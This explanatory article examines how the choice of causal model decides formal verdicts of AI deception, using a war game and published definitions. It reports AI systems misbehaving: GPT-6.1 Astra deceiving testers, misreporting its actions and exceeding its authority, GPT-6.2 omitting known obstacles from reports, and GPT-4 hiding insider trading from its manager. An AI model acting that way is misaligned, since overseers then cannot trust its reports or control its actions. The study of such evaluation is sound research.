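# How the choice of causal model can decide whether an AI system is found to have deceived, and how to guard against it

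## What a formal deception verdict is and who has a stake in it

A formal deception verdict is the yes-or-no answer that a mathematical definition of deception gives for one AI system in one causal model. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each depends on the others, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one from outside. Such definitions grew out of work, mostly since 2018, in which computer scientists defined ideas such as blame, intention and deception in terms of causal models so that a program could check whether they apply.

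Arguments about whether a chatbot "really" deceived someone tend to stall on what the chatbot believes or wants. A formal definition is attractive because it replaces those questions with conditions on behaviour. But the verdict depends on the causal model, and a person has to build that model by choosing the variables, deciding who observes what, and specifying each party's goals. Two competent people can choose different variables for the same episode, and the same definition can then be met in one model but not in the other. When a product launch or a lawsuit depends on the verdict, some of the people who could build the model have a reason to prefer one version.

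### Causal models and causal games

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the trolley problem as a small example. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the one dies, and let each be 0 otherwise. The equations O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A then describe the whole situation. Factors outside the model, called exogenous variables, determine the bystander's choice. A *setting* assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and once it is known, the equations determine everything else.

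An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a value set from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, if someone lifts the five people off the track, O₁ is 0 whatever the bystander does, while O₂ still equals A. A bystander who meant to save the five then has no reason to pull the lever. The intention test below consists mostly of applying this reasoning to a machine.

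*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Predictions need only observational data. To work out what an intervention would do, the modeller must also know which way the causal arrows run. Counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case, had something been different) require the underlying deterministic equations as well. Definitions of deception rely on counterfactuals, so they need the strongest assumptions of the three, which the modeller has to make.

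Ordinary causal models don't represent anyone's goals. An influence diagram does, by sorting the variables into three kinds: chance variables, which nature determines; decision variables, which an agent determines; and utility variables, which record how well the agent does. An influence diagram has only one decision-maker, and as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out, strategy enters only when several agents decide in response to one another. A *structural causal game* covers that case. In Hammond and colleagues' version, each decision variable has no probability distribution until its agent chooses one, and each agent has its own utilities. An arrow into a decision variable is an information link, which means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's other end before deciding. A policy is a rule for what an agent does given each thing it might observe. Policies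 form a Nash equilibrium when no agent could do better by changing only its own.

### The definition of deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give the definition in a compact form, which they take from earlier work by Ward with Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if

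1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are both tested through behaviour, so nobody has to look inside the system. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome certain to happen anyway. Applying this test requires someone to specify the other policy, which is called the reference policy.

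Philosophers usually say that a deceiver intends to produce a false *belief*. In the formal definition, S has to intend T's *decision*, and T's false belief only has to accompany it. This makes the test easier to run, since decisions can be observed, but the definition contains no direct check that S intended the false belief.

The intention test has its own literature. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the money been coming anyway, Bob would have left the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. Had the car been doomed anyway, he would still have lit the match, so he did not intend to destroy it, though he knew that he would. In symbols, where π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ the reference policy, the agent intends a set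 of outcomes if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\,U \mid \text{those outcomes held as they would be under } \pi\,].$$

The left side is what the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is what it would expect from the reference policy if the outcomes came about regardless. Ward and colleagues also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes, and no smaller set of settings in which to hold them fixed, satisfies the inequality. Without this requirement, every side effect could count as intended along with the real aim.

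They also distinguish two ways of reading the model. It can represent the world as the agent believes it to be, which is the usual reading for judging intent, or the world as it is, which is more useful to an observer who can see only the agent's behaviour. For the second reading, they give a version of the test that needs no utilities and instead checks whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is held fixed. The two versions provably agree, but only for an agent that does as well as possible under every intervention and never changes policy without a strict gain. Real systems meet that condition only approximately, at best.

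*AI Deception*, a long survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects and does not require intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief inconsistent with the signaller's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action actually or potentially benefits the signaller. The receiver's belief need not be false. Dropping intention means there is no reference policy to dispute, but "benefit" and "belief" still have to be specified. The definition also counts a system as deceptive if it misleads people by accident and happens to benefit.

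### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues try their definition on a game small enough to work through by hand. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own type, but T does not. S defends or retreats, and T sees which before choosing to attack or hold off. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T holds off, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

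In the equilibrium they study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. Since S defends whatever its type, T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and the probability that S is strong stays at 0.9. Holding off earns T 0.9 on average, and attacking earns 0.1. Threatening to attack if S retreats doesn't lower T's payoff, because S never retreats.

For S, the natural comparison is the honest policy: defend when strong, retreat when weak. That is the reference policy.

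| S's policy | S's utility if strong (0.9) | S's utility if weak (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with T certain not to attack | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

S bluffs by always defending, because this earns 0.1 more than honesty. If T were certain to hold off, honesty would earn 3.0 and bluffing 2.9, so S would switch to honesty. Under the intention test, this means S intends for T to hold off.

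The minimality clause narrows down when S intends T's restraint. Holding that restraint fixed only where S is weak is enough for the honest policy to earn 3.0. If it is fixed only where S is strong, the honest policy still earns 2.8, because T leaves an honest, strong S alone anyway. So S intends the restraint exactly when S is weak and has something to hide.

When S is weak, the relevant proposition is "S is strong". T holds off, as it would if it had observed a strong S, but it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S does not believe this. (The printed example says here that S does not believe it is *weak*, but the definition needs "strong".) All the conditions hold, so S deceives T whenever S is weak, which is one game in ten.

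S meets the non-belief condition in a slightly odd way, though. S knows that it is weak, but the behavioural test does not detect this. S defends whether it observes strength or weakness, so its behaviour does not respond to the proposition, and under the test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The test gives the right result here, but it would give the same result for a signaller that had no idea of its own type and always defended out of habit. Only the intention test would then prevent a finding of deception.

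### What the person running the check must supply

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a short program. For each setting of the game, it works out whether S intends T's decision, what S and T believe, and whether the proposition is true. It reports deception as soon as it finds one setting in which all the conditions hold. There is no probability threshold, so a setting that comes up one time in a million would count, just as one that comes up one time in ten does. Before the program can run, someone must give it all of the following.

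| Input | Its value in the war game |
|---|---|
| The graph: variables, arrows and information links | S's type, two decisions and two utilities; S observes its type, T observes only S's action |
| The numbers: probabilities and payoffs | 0.9 for strong; 2 and 1 for S; 1 for T |
| The policies that S and T follow | S always defends; T attacks only after a retreat |
| The reference policy | Defend if strong, retreat if weak |
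| The signaller | S |
| The target | T |
| The proposition | "S is strong" |

Of these, an investigator could in principle observe only the policies, and the rest is description. Even the policies may be open to choice if the investigator derives them from the model instead of watching the system, because games often have several equilibria. This game has at least one more, in which S always retreats and T attacks only a defender. It is perverse, since a strong S gives up its preferred action to avoid being misread, but neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The graph and the payoffs therefore don't determine which policies to use in the analysis.

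The verdict also depends on the reference policy. The check acts as a *shield* during training, blocking any new policy that counts as deceptive relative to the current reference. Whenever training finds a better policy that passes, that policy becomes the new reference. The standard therefore changes during training, and the first reference has to be a policy that somebody already knows to be safe.

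In the war game, and in a second game where S reports a number and can occasionally gain by misreporting it, S learned the best honest policy when trained with the shield. The rival method, which cuts the causal path from S's action to T's decision during training, did equally well in the war game. In the second game, S learned nothing useful under the rival method because it could gain reward only by influencing T. The authors acknowledge that these are toy problems with a single time step, and that checking every setting may become intractable in realistic problems.

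Writers in this tradition acknowledge how much depends on the modeller. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, reduce an agent's blame according to how costly the better action would have been, and they note that which variables count as costs "depends in part on the modeler". That is harmless in a research paper, but it matters more when someone is paying for the answer.

### Who gains from which verdict

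The developer of the system usually wants a verdict of no deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the flagship model it released in September 2026, calls Astra "our most aligned model". It cites a test in which the previous model, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The test measured overstepping limits rather than deception, but it shows that good behaviour has become a selling point. The financial stakes are large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

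An auditor paid by the developer has a weaker version of the same interest, because it wants to be hired again. If two causal models both look defensible, it can, without falsifying anything, choose the one that leads to a verdict of no deception.

Others benefit from a finding of deception. A rival can use it to win customers from the developer, a litigant can use it in court, and a campaigner can use it to press for regulation. Some auditors also benefit, if they build their reputations by exposing deceptive systems or if someone hostile to the developer is paying them. One litigant with such a stake is James Uthmeier, attorney general of Florida. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, he petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A finding that those models deceive would help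 him, even if he never asks for a formal one.

*Strategic model choice* is choosing variables or other parts of a model because of the verdict they produce. It can favor either a finding of deception or a finding of no deception, and the person doing it may be only half aware of it.

OpenAI's next model shows that a finding of deception can have large consequences, and that interests are less clear-cut than the list above suggests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. In internal tests, the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it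 had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI thus reached a deception verdict against its own model and gave up a launch over it. One reading is that its staff applied their standard and accepted the consequences. But a developer loses far less by reaching that verdict before release than when millions of people already use the model. OpenAI also kept most of what it had built, because the same base model will underlie later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget. The engineering involved a trade-off as well. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model had become less prone to stopping before it finished a task, and that Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in bounds.

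Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these considerations mattered, partly because they do not know what OpenAI measured. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The public account also leaves out who counted as the target, which false statement the target believed, and what an honest report would have looked like.

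The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. Its record is mixed on the issue that led to GPT-6.1's replacement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as saying that the new model and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Whether such an omission is deception depends on the model's reason for it, which the quotation does not give. If the model leaves the obstacle out so that the user will accept the work, the omission may well be deception under the definition of Sahbane and colleagues. If it leaves the obstacle out because its summaries are short, and would write the same summary for a user certain to accept the work anyway, the omission does not meet the intention test. OpenAI disclosed the regression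 and released the model. Nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-6.1 was much worse on the same measure or whether OpenAI had changed its view of what it could tolerate.

### What findings about frontier models rest on

No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a finding of deception about a current frontier model that rests on a formal causal verdict. Existing findings rest on behavioural tests, in which an evaluator puts the model in a situation where a misleading report would be convenient and scores what it says. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on deceptive interactions with users, with two parts called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". It also lists separate alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker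 Deception". These headings describe situations where a model might mislead someone, not causal models, and the public reporting on GPT-6.1 doesn't mention a causal model either.

Ward and colleagues have come closest to a formal deception verdict on a widely used commercial model. They applied their behavioural intention test to a handful of chats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but tested only for intention, not deception. In one chat, a user who fears a heart attack asks whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Its advice changed once the ambulance was certain to come, so by the test it had intended to get an ambulance there.

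They include another conversation to show how the test can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user made the same request and added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once the user had that knowledge. More likely, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was. The evaluator meant to fix only the user's knowledge but also changed whether GPT-4 recognized the text, a variable that the causal model of the conversation left out.

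## Modelling choices that flip the verdict

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, treat the choice of variables in a causal model as partly subjective. Once the variables are chosen, the equations between them are objectively right or wrong, because anyone could in principle change one variable and see what happens to the others. In their example of a serious car crash, a traffic engineer blames the design of the road, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each can build a defensible model in which that factor is the cause.

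The modeller has the same freedom when judging deception, and the war game is small enough to show how much. In every version below, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats, so only the description changes. Under the original description, S deceives T because S would switch to honesty if T were certain to hold off (3.0 against 2.9), and because T believes a weak S is strong. A modeller could give a respectable reason for each change, so a bad motive is hard to detect from the model alone.

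### What T believes and does

The first modelling choice is the proposition. Replacing "S is strong" with "S is defending" changes the verdict to "no deception". T holds off when it sees S defend and would have attacked had it seen S retreat, so T believes that S is defending, which is true. S still intends T to hold off, but T has no false belief about the proposition in any setting.

The argument for this proposition is that S made no claim about its strength. It showed T where it stood on the field, and it really did stand there. A developer could argue in the same way that a coding assistant which reported "all tests passed" told the user only that the tests had passed, and left open whether they were any good. (Defendants in perjury cases have relied on literal truth too.)

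*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which restates the definition used here, says that deception does not require a lie, since a signaller can deceive with true statements or by leaving something out. This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the developer has made a mistake. The definition covers deceiving somebody *about a proposition*, and S does not deceive T about whether it is defending. It would be wrong to shorten this result to "S does not deceive T", because that leaves out the proposition.

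An analyst could guard against that by running the check on every proposition about the model's variables, including "S is strong". But if the modeller leaves S's type out of the graph, the analyst can't state the damaging proposition in the model, so the check will miss it.

How the model represents T's decision matters just as much, because under the definition T's beliefs can be identified only from what T does. Suppose the model records whether T sends headquarters a report at the end of the day, which it always does, instead of whether T attacks. T would send the report whether it had observed a strong S or a weak one, so it fails the behavioural test for believing that S is strong, and the verdict is again "no deception".

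The intention test fails as well. In this model, S's payoffs depend directly on its type and action and already include the consequences of an attack, so making T's report certain doesn't change them. Honesty still earns 2.8 and bluffing 2.9.

Someone may choose a variable like this innocently, because it is the one that was logged. For example, a company may know that a user opened a chatbot's summary but, perhaps for privacy reasons, have no record of what the user did after reading it.

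Halpern and Hitchcock give a reason to object to such a variable: they require a variable's range of values to be wide enough to represent the relationships in the story. In one of their examples, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers do so. When orders conflict, the soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer. If each officer's variable has only the values "march" and "no order", the model cannot represent conflicting orders, so it cannot represent the major's authority. Adding the value "some other order" solves the problem. Similarly, in the war game, a variable that takes the same value in every case cannot represent T being fooled.

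Coarse variables can also create an intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the five people survive only because the trolley hits the man on the loop and stops. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the bystander who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death, because in that model the death stops the trolley. They regard the single variable as appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

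Ward and colleagues use a similar case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's own model of the world, the uncle and the pedestrian are two different people, so he did not intend to kill the man he hit. A model of the actual world would treat them as the same person, and could make the accident look like the murder Louis had planned.

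In both examples, the verdict depends on how the agent itself divides up the situation. We have ordinary evidence of how a person does this, but there is no agreed way to find out how a language model does, so the modeller has more room to choose.

### What S could see and what it could have done

Another variant keeps the original proposition and T's original decision but deletes the information link from S's type to S's decision. S can no longer defend when strong and retreat when weak, because it doesn't know its type. Only constant policies and random mixtures of them remain, so the reference policy has to be "always retreat".

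When T is certain to hold off, always retreating earns S 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 more in the one game in ten where it is weak. That averages 2.1, against 2.9 for always defending. If S defends with probability p, it averages 2.1 + 0.8p, so any chance of retreating lowers its score. S has no reason to switch from always defending, so it does not intend T's restraint. The verdict is "no deception", even though T is just as wrong about a weak S as before.

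It is often reasonable to ask whether an AI system observed a relevant fact, which may have been buried in a long document or in the output of a tool that the system called and then ignored. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a case where there may have been nothing to observe. A user asks a language model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7.

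The model was not holding a 7 before it gave its last answer. Suppose the experimenter makes every step deterministic except that answer, and plays the game many times. The model is in the same state in every game until it gives the last answer, yet the answers can differ, so no particular number can have been in place beforehand. A modeller who draws an information link from "the secret number" to the model's replies therefore represents the model as having access to something that did not exist, and deleting the link corrects this mistake.

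S's type is different because it exists whether or not S observes it. But a signaller that always defends behaves the same with or without the link, so we cannot tell from its past games which graph is right.

If the modeller restores the link, the honest policy becomes available again, but the definition doesn't require the modeller to use it as the reference. If the modeller keeps "always retreat" as the reference, the figures are still 2.1 against 2.9, and the verdict is still "no deception".

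If we count only the games in which S is weak, the verdict is "deception". With T certain to hold off, a weak S earns 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would switch to retreating, which means it intends T's restraint. This doesn't show in the average over all games because "always retreat" also makes a strong S retreat, and S loses a point that way in nine games out of ten. When S is weak, "always retreat" and the honest policy both have it retreat, so using either as the reference gives the same verdict.

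The published work is compatible with both procedures. Ward and colleagues compare expected utilities over all settings but hold the outcome fixed only in some of them. To explain why, they give the example of a spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal does not get through, and if a submarine then enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not send it there. Fixing the outcome only in the relevant settings excludes such accidents, but an odd reference policy can still lose so much in the strong cases that the weak ones do not affect the result. Sahbane and colleagues' program fixes a setting before computing intention, which is more naturally read as judging each case separately. Both procedures find deception when the reference is the honest policy, but they disagree when it is "always retreat".

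A developer trains one policy for all users, which is a reason to judge it on average. It is also reasonable to judge each case separately, because a user who was misled may not care that the same policy would have been harmless in nine other cases.

Choosing "always retreat" is also defensible if retreating is what a cautious commander does by default. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller specify a *reference set* of alternative actions, and they acknowledge that this may look like too much flexibility. They respond that people often compare an action with doing nothing, or with what everyone expected. They illustrate the effect with a man choosing between two jobs that pay $1,000 each. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7.

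His intentions depend on which alternative his choice is compared with, even though his behaviour and preferences stay the same. If the alternative is to take no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. Neither benefit alone is worth 7 to him, but getting both without working would be worth 8. If the alternative is the job his parents prefer, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

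### What S wants

In the original game, the action that earns S its extra point depends on its type. Suppose instead that S gets the extra point for defending, whether it is strong or weak. Always defending then earns 2 + 1 = 3 in every game. If T were certain to hold off, the honest policy would earn 3 when S is strong but only 2 when it is weak, an average of 2.9. S would still always defend, so it does not intend T's restraint, and the verdict is "no deception".

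Always defending is S's best response to T under both versions of S's utility. With the original payoffs, always defending earns S 2.9 and honesty earns 2.8; with the flat taste, the figures are 3.0 and 2.7. An observer would therefore see the same behaviour in both cases, however many games they watched.

A little algebra shows how wide the gap is. Besides the 2 points for avoiding an attack, let a weak S get *b* for retreating and *c* for defending. A strong S defends under both policies, so only the weak case can separate them. Then

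- a weak S does at least as well by bluffing as by retreating if 2 + *c* ≥ *b*, or *b* − *c* ≤ 2;
- S intends T's restraint if 2 + *b* ≥ 2 + *c*, or *b* − *c* ≥ 0.

An observer who sees a weak S defend can infer only that *b* − *c* is at most 2, but the verdict depends on whether *b* − *c* is negative. In the original game *b* − *c* is 1, and with the flat taste it is −1. Even a preference of a hundredth of a point decides the verdict, which is "no deception" if a weak S prefers defending and "deception" if it prefers retreating.

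This helps a hostile auditor as much as a developer. Suppose that S does have the flat taste, but the auditor leaves it out, so that the model contains only the 2 points for avoiding an attack. Always defending then earns 2, and so does honesty if T is certain to hold off. Whether S intends T's restraint therefore depends on whether indifference counts as willingness to switch. It does under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which only requires the alternative to be at least as good, and under the inequality that Ward and colleagues use. The verdict is therefore "deception", even though S would have defended anyway. If the definition required S to do strictly better by switching, the same omission would lead to a verdict of "no deception". This issue doesn't arise in the original war game, because honesty there is strictly better once T is certain to hold off.

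The developer can say that systems do have habits. A language model trained on thousands of confident, tidy reports may write another one regardless of what the reader will do with it. The auditor can answer that a causal model shouldn't include a motive without independent evidence, and that wanting to avoid attack is the one motive everybody accepts. Both arguments have some merit. An experiment that guaranteed S its safety could help decide between them, but more observations of the same behaviour could not.

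Shkolnikov analyses a simulated stock trader that may or may not have traded on inside information and is later asked whether it did. Denying a trade that took place protects the trader's gains, whereas confessing to one that never happened gains it nothing. If the trader prefers only the profitable falsehood, Shkolnikov treats this as evidence that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to the choice. But a system with a fixed habit of denying trades would show the same pattern, answering falsely after trading and truthfully after not trading, whatever the gains. The comparison therefore rules out a general tendency to give false answers, but not a fixed preference for one answer. Shkolnikov reserves a stronger term, "deception-sensitive preference", for a preference that changes with the advantage the system can expect from misleading the recipient.

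The definition in *AI Deception* leaves out intention. Under it, S's preference about defending doesn't matter, because T's restraint is worth 2 points to S in either version. The choice of proposition and of T's decision still matters just as much, because the definition depends on what the receiver believed and did. However, *AI Deception* treats analyses of intention as essential where a system's adversarial goals are explicit.

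### Who counts as the signaller

So far S has been a single agent. A deployed AI system is usually a trained model inside other software, which adds instructions, selects among outputs and connects the model to tools. An operator configures that software and may have written the instructions. Whoever builds the causal model has to choose whether the trained model, the surrounding software or the operator makes the decision in it.

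*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Sahbane and colleagues adopt this criterion for their games. A thermostat does not meet it, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, when an AI system learns by trial and error, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

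A developer would be too quick to conclude from this that a released language model, with its weights frozen, is not an agent and therefore cannot deceive anyone. A user can tell it that circumstances have changed, and its answer may change accordingly, as GPT-4's advice did when the user mentioned the ambulance. Whether it is then adapting its policy or following one fixed policy that takes the user's words as input is again partly up to the modeller.

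Assigning the decision to the operator can also flip the verdict. Suppose an operator with the same payoffs as S gives S a standing order before each battle, without knowing S's type, and S carries it out mechanically. The operator is now the signaller. If the model allows only two orders, "defend" and "retreat", the figures are the same as in the game without the information link, 2.9 against 2.1, and the operator does not deceive T. S does not deceive T either, because it is not an agent in this model.

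If the model also allows the order "defend if strong, retreat if weak", the operator could have ordered honest behaviour. If T were certain to hold off, that order would earn 3.0 against 2.9, so the operator intends T's restraint and deceives T whenever S is weak. The shorter list of orders may be accurate if the software offers only two settings, but it may also leave out the instruction that would have made the system honest.

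Splitting a system into parts can hide an intention. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one component, the critic, aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude from a standard analysis of incentives that the system is not trying to influence its environment or its reward, which is plainly false of the whole system. An engineer may make this mistake just by following the architecture diagram. Treating each component as a separate agent avoids the mistake but requires a different analysis. Treating the two as a single agent gives the expected result, that the system tries to influence both its environment and its reward.

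Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint will classify the thermometer as the decision, and one who leaves out the readings will classify it as the goal. None of these modellers has made an error. Their algorithm finds decisions and goals from experiments, but somebody first has to supply the variables. Kenton and colleagues note that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds an agent at all.

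Even an agreed graph can leave the system's boundary unclear. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a proposal for a content recommender that would maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks. Its proposers concluded from their graph that the recommender would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that if engineers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. On that reading, the recommender does influence people in a goal-directed way. The graph does not show whether the training process is part of the system.

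Shkolnikov distinguishes two parts of a language model. At each step, the first scores every possible next word or word fragment, and the second selects one, often partly at random. If the scores favour the truth and the random draw produces a falsehood, Shkolnikov attributes the falsehood to the draw. His example is a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the machine chose that combination for its effect on anyone, even though it looks like a plan to deceive.

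The distinction helps someone studying how the model works. It is less persuasive as a defence of a product, because the developer or operator chose how much randomness to use, and customers receive the selected text rather than the scores.

Shkolnikov also considers who supplied the goal. He compares a language model to a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the objective, and notes that changing the instructions substantially changed how often GPT-4 made the trade. These points are a reason not to attribute a deceptive aim of its own to GPT-4. They don't settle whether GPT-4 deceived the manager, because Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to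 come from outside.

### What counts as normal

The modeller must also choose which alternatives to take seriously. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Yet the equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone, where it seems reasonable to call both causes. A definition of causation that uses only the equations must therefore give the same answer in both cases.

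Their solution is to rank possible worlds (complete assignments of values to the variables) from more to less normal. To show that one event caused another, the modeller may appeal only to alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the modeller may not appeal to the alternative in which the coffee is poisoned and the antidote matters.

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that their account lets a modeller defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. The definition of deception in the war game doesn't rank worlds by normality, but it requires S to cause T's decision, so an analyst who interprets "cause" in Halpern and Hitchcock's way introduces such a ranking.

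Suppose a weak S defends and T holds off. To show that defending caused T to hold off, the analyst needs an alternative in which S retreats. If every world with a retreat ranks as less normal than the actual one, the analyst cannot use that alternative. Defending then does not count as a cause of T holding off, so the verdict is "no deception".

Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm that affect people's causal judgments, and each could supply an innocent reason for a ranking. They include statistical norms, moral norms, institutional policies, and norms about how an organ or a machine is supposed to work. In one experiment they cite, people read about a department that let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to take them. People were more likely to treat the professor's action as a cause than the assistant's, even though the situations were otherwise similar.

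In the war game, two of these norms rank a retreat in opposite ways. S never retreats, so by frequency a retreat is maximally abnormal. By a moral norm of honesty, a weak S ought to retreat, so a retreat is more normal than what S did, and defending counts as a cause after all. Ranking by frequency is awkward here because the more reliably a system misleads people, the more normal its conduct becomes, and the harder it is to show that the conduct caused anything. An analyst who wants a finding of deception can also rank all worlds equally, which restores the unrestricted test. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect general principles to single out one correct ranking, though they think such principles give critics a basis for argument.

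The table lists the versions of the war game. The figures compare S's utility from always defending with its utility from the reference policy if T were certain to make the recorded decision either way. In the two operator versions, the figures are the operator's utilities instead of S's.

| Change to the model | Always defend | Reference policy | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | All conditions hold when S is weak | Deception |
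| Proposition is "S is defending" | 2.9 | 3.0 | T's belief is true | No deception |
| T's decision is to send a daily report | 2.9 | 2.8 | T has no belief about S's type; no intention | No deception |
| S does not observe its type | 2.9 | 2.1 | No intention | No deception |
| Reference is "always retreat", on average | 2.9 | 2.1 | No intention | No deception |
| Reference is "always retreat", weak case only | 2.0 | 3.0 | S intends T's restraint | Deception |
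| S has a flat taste for defending | 3.0 | 2.9 | No intention | No deception |
| S has the flat taste, but the auditor omits it | 2.0 | 2.0 | S intends T's restraint, if indifference counts | Deception |
| Operator decides, with two possible orders | 2.9 | 2.1 | No intention; S is not an agent | No deception |
| Operator decides, and can order honesty | 2.9 | 3.0 | Operator intends T's restraint | Deception by the operator |
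| Retreating ranks as abnormal | 2.9 | 3.0 | Defending does not cause T's restraint | No deception |

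## How far a motivated modeller can move a result

In the war game, one change to the model reversed the verdict, but the model did not have to fit any data. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much freedom a modeller keeps when the data are real and fixed. Their results concern correlations and predictions, which are easier to check than intentions.

### False correlations from true data

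Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021), in *Cheating with Models*, imagine an analyst who wants to convince an audience that two variables are strongly related. The analyst has unlimited, accurate data, and can choose which other variables to include and how to draw the causal arrows between them. The model has a linear equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes, fitted to the data in the usual way. The audience checks only that the fitted model gives the right distribution for each variable on its own.

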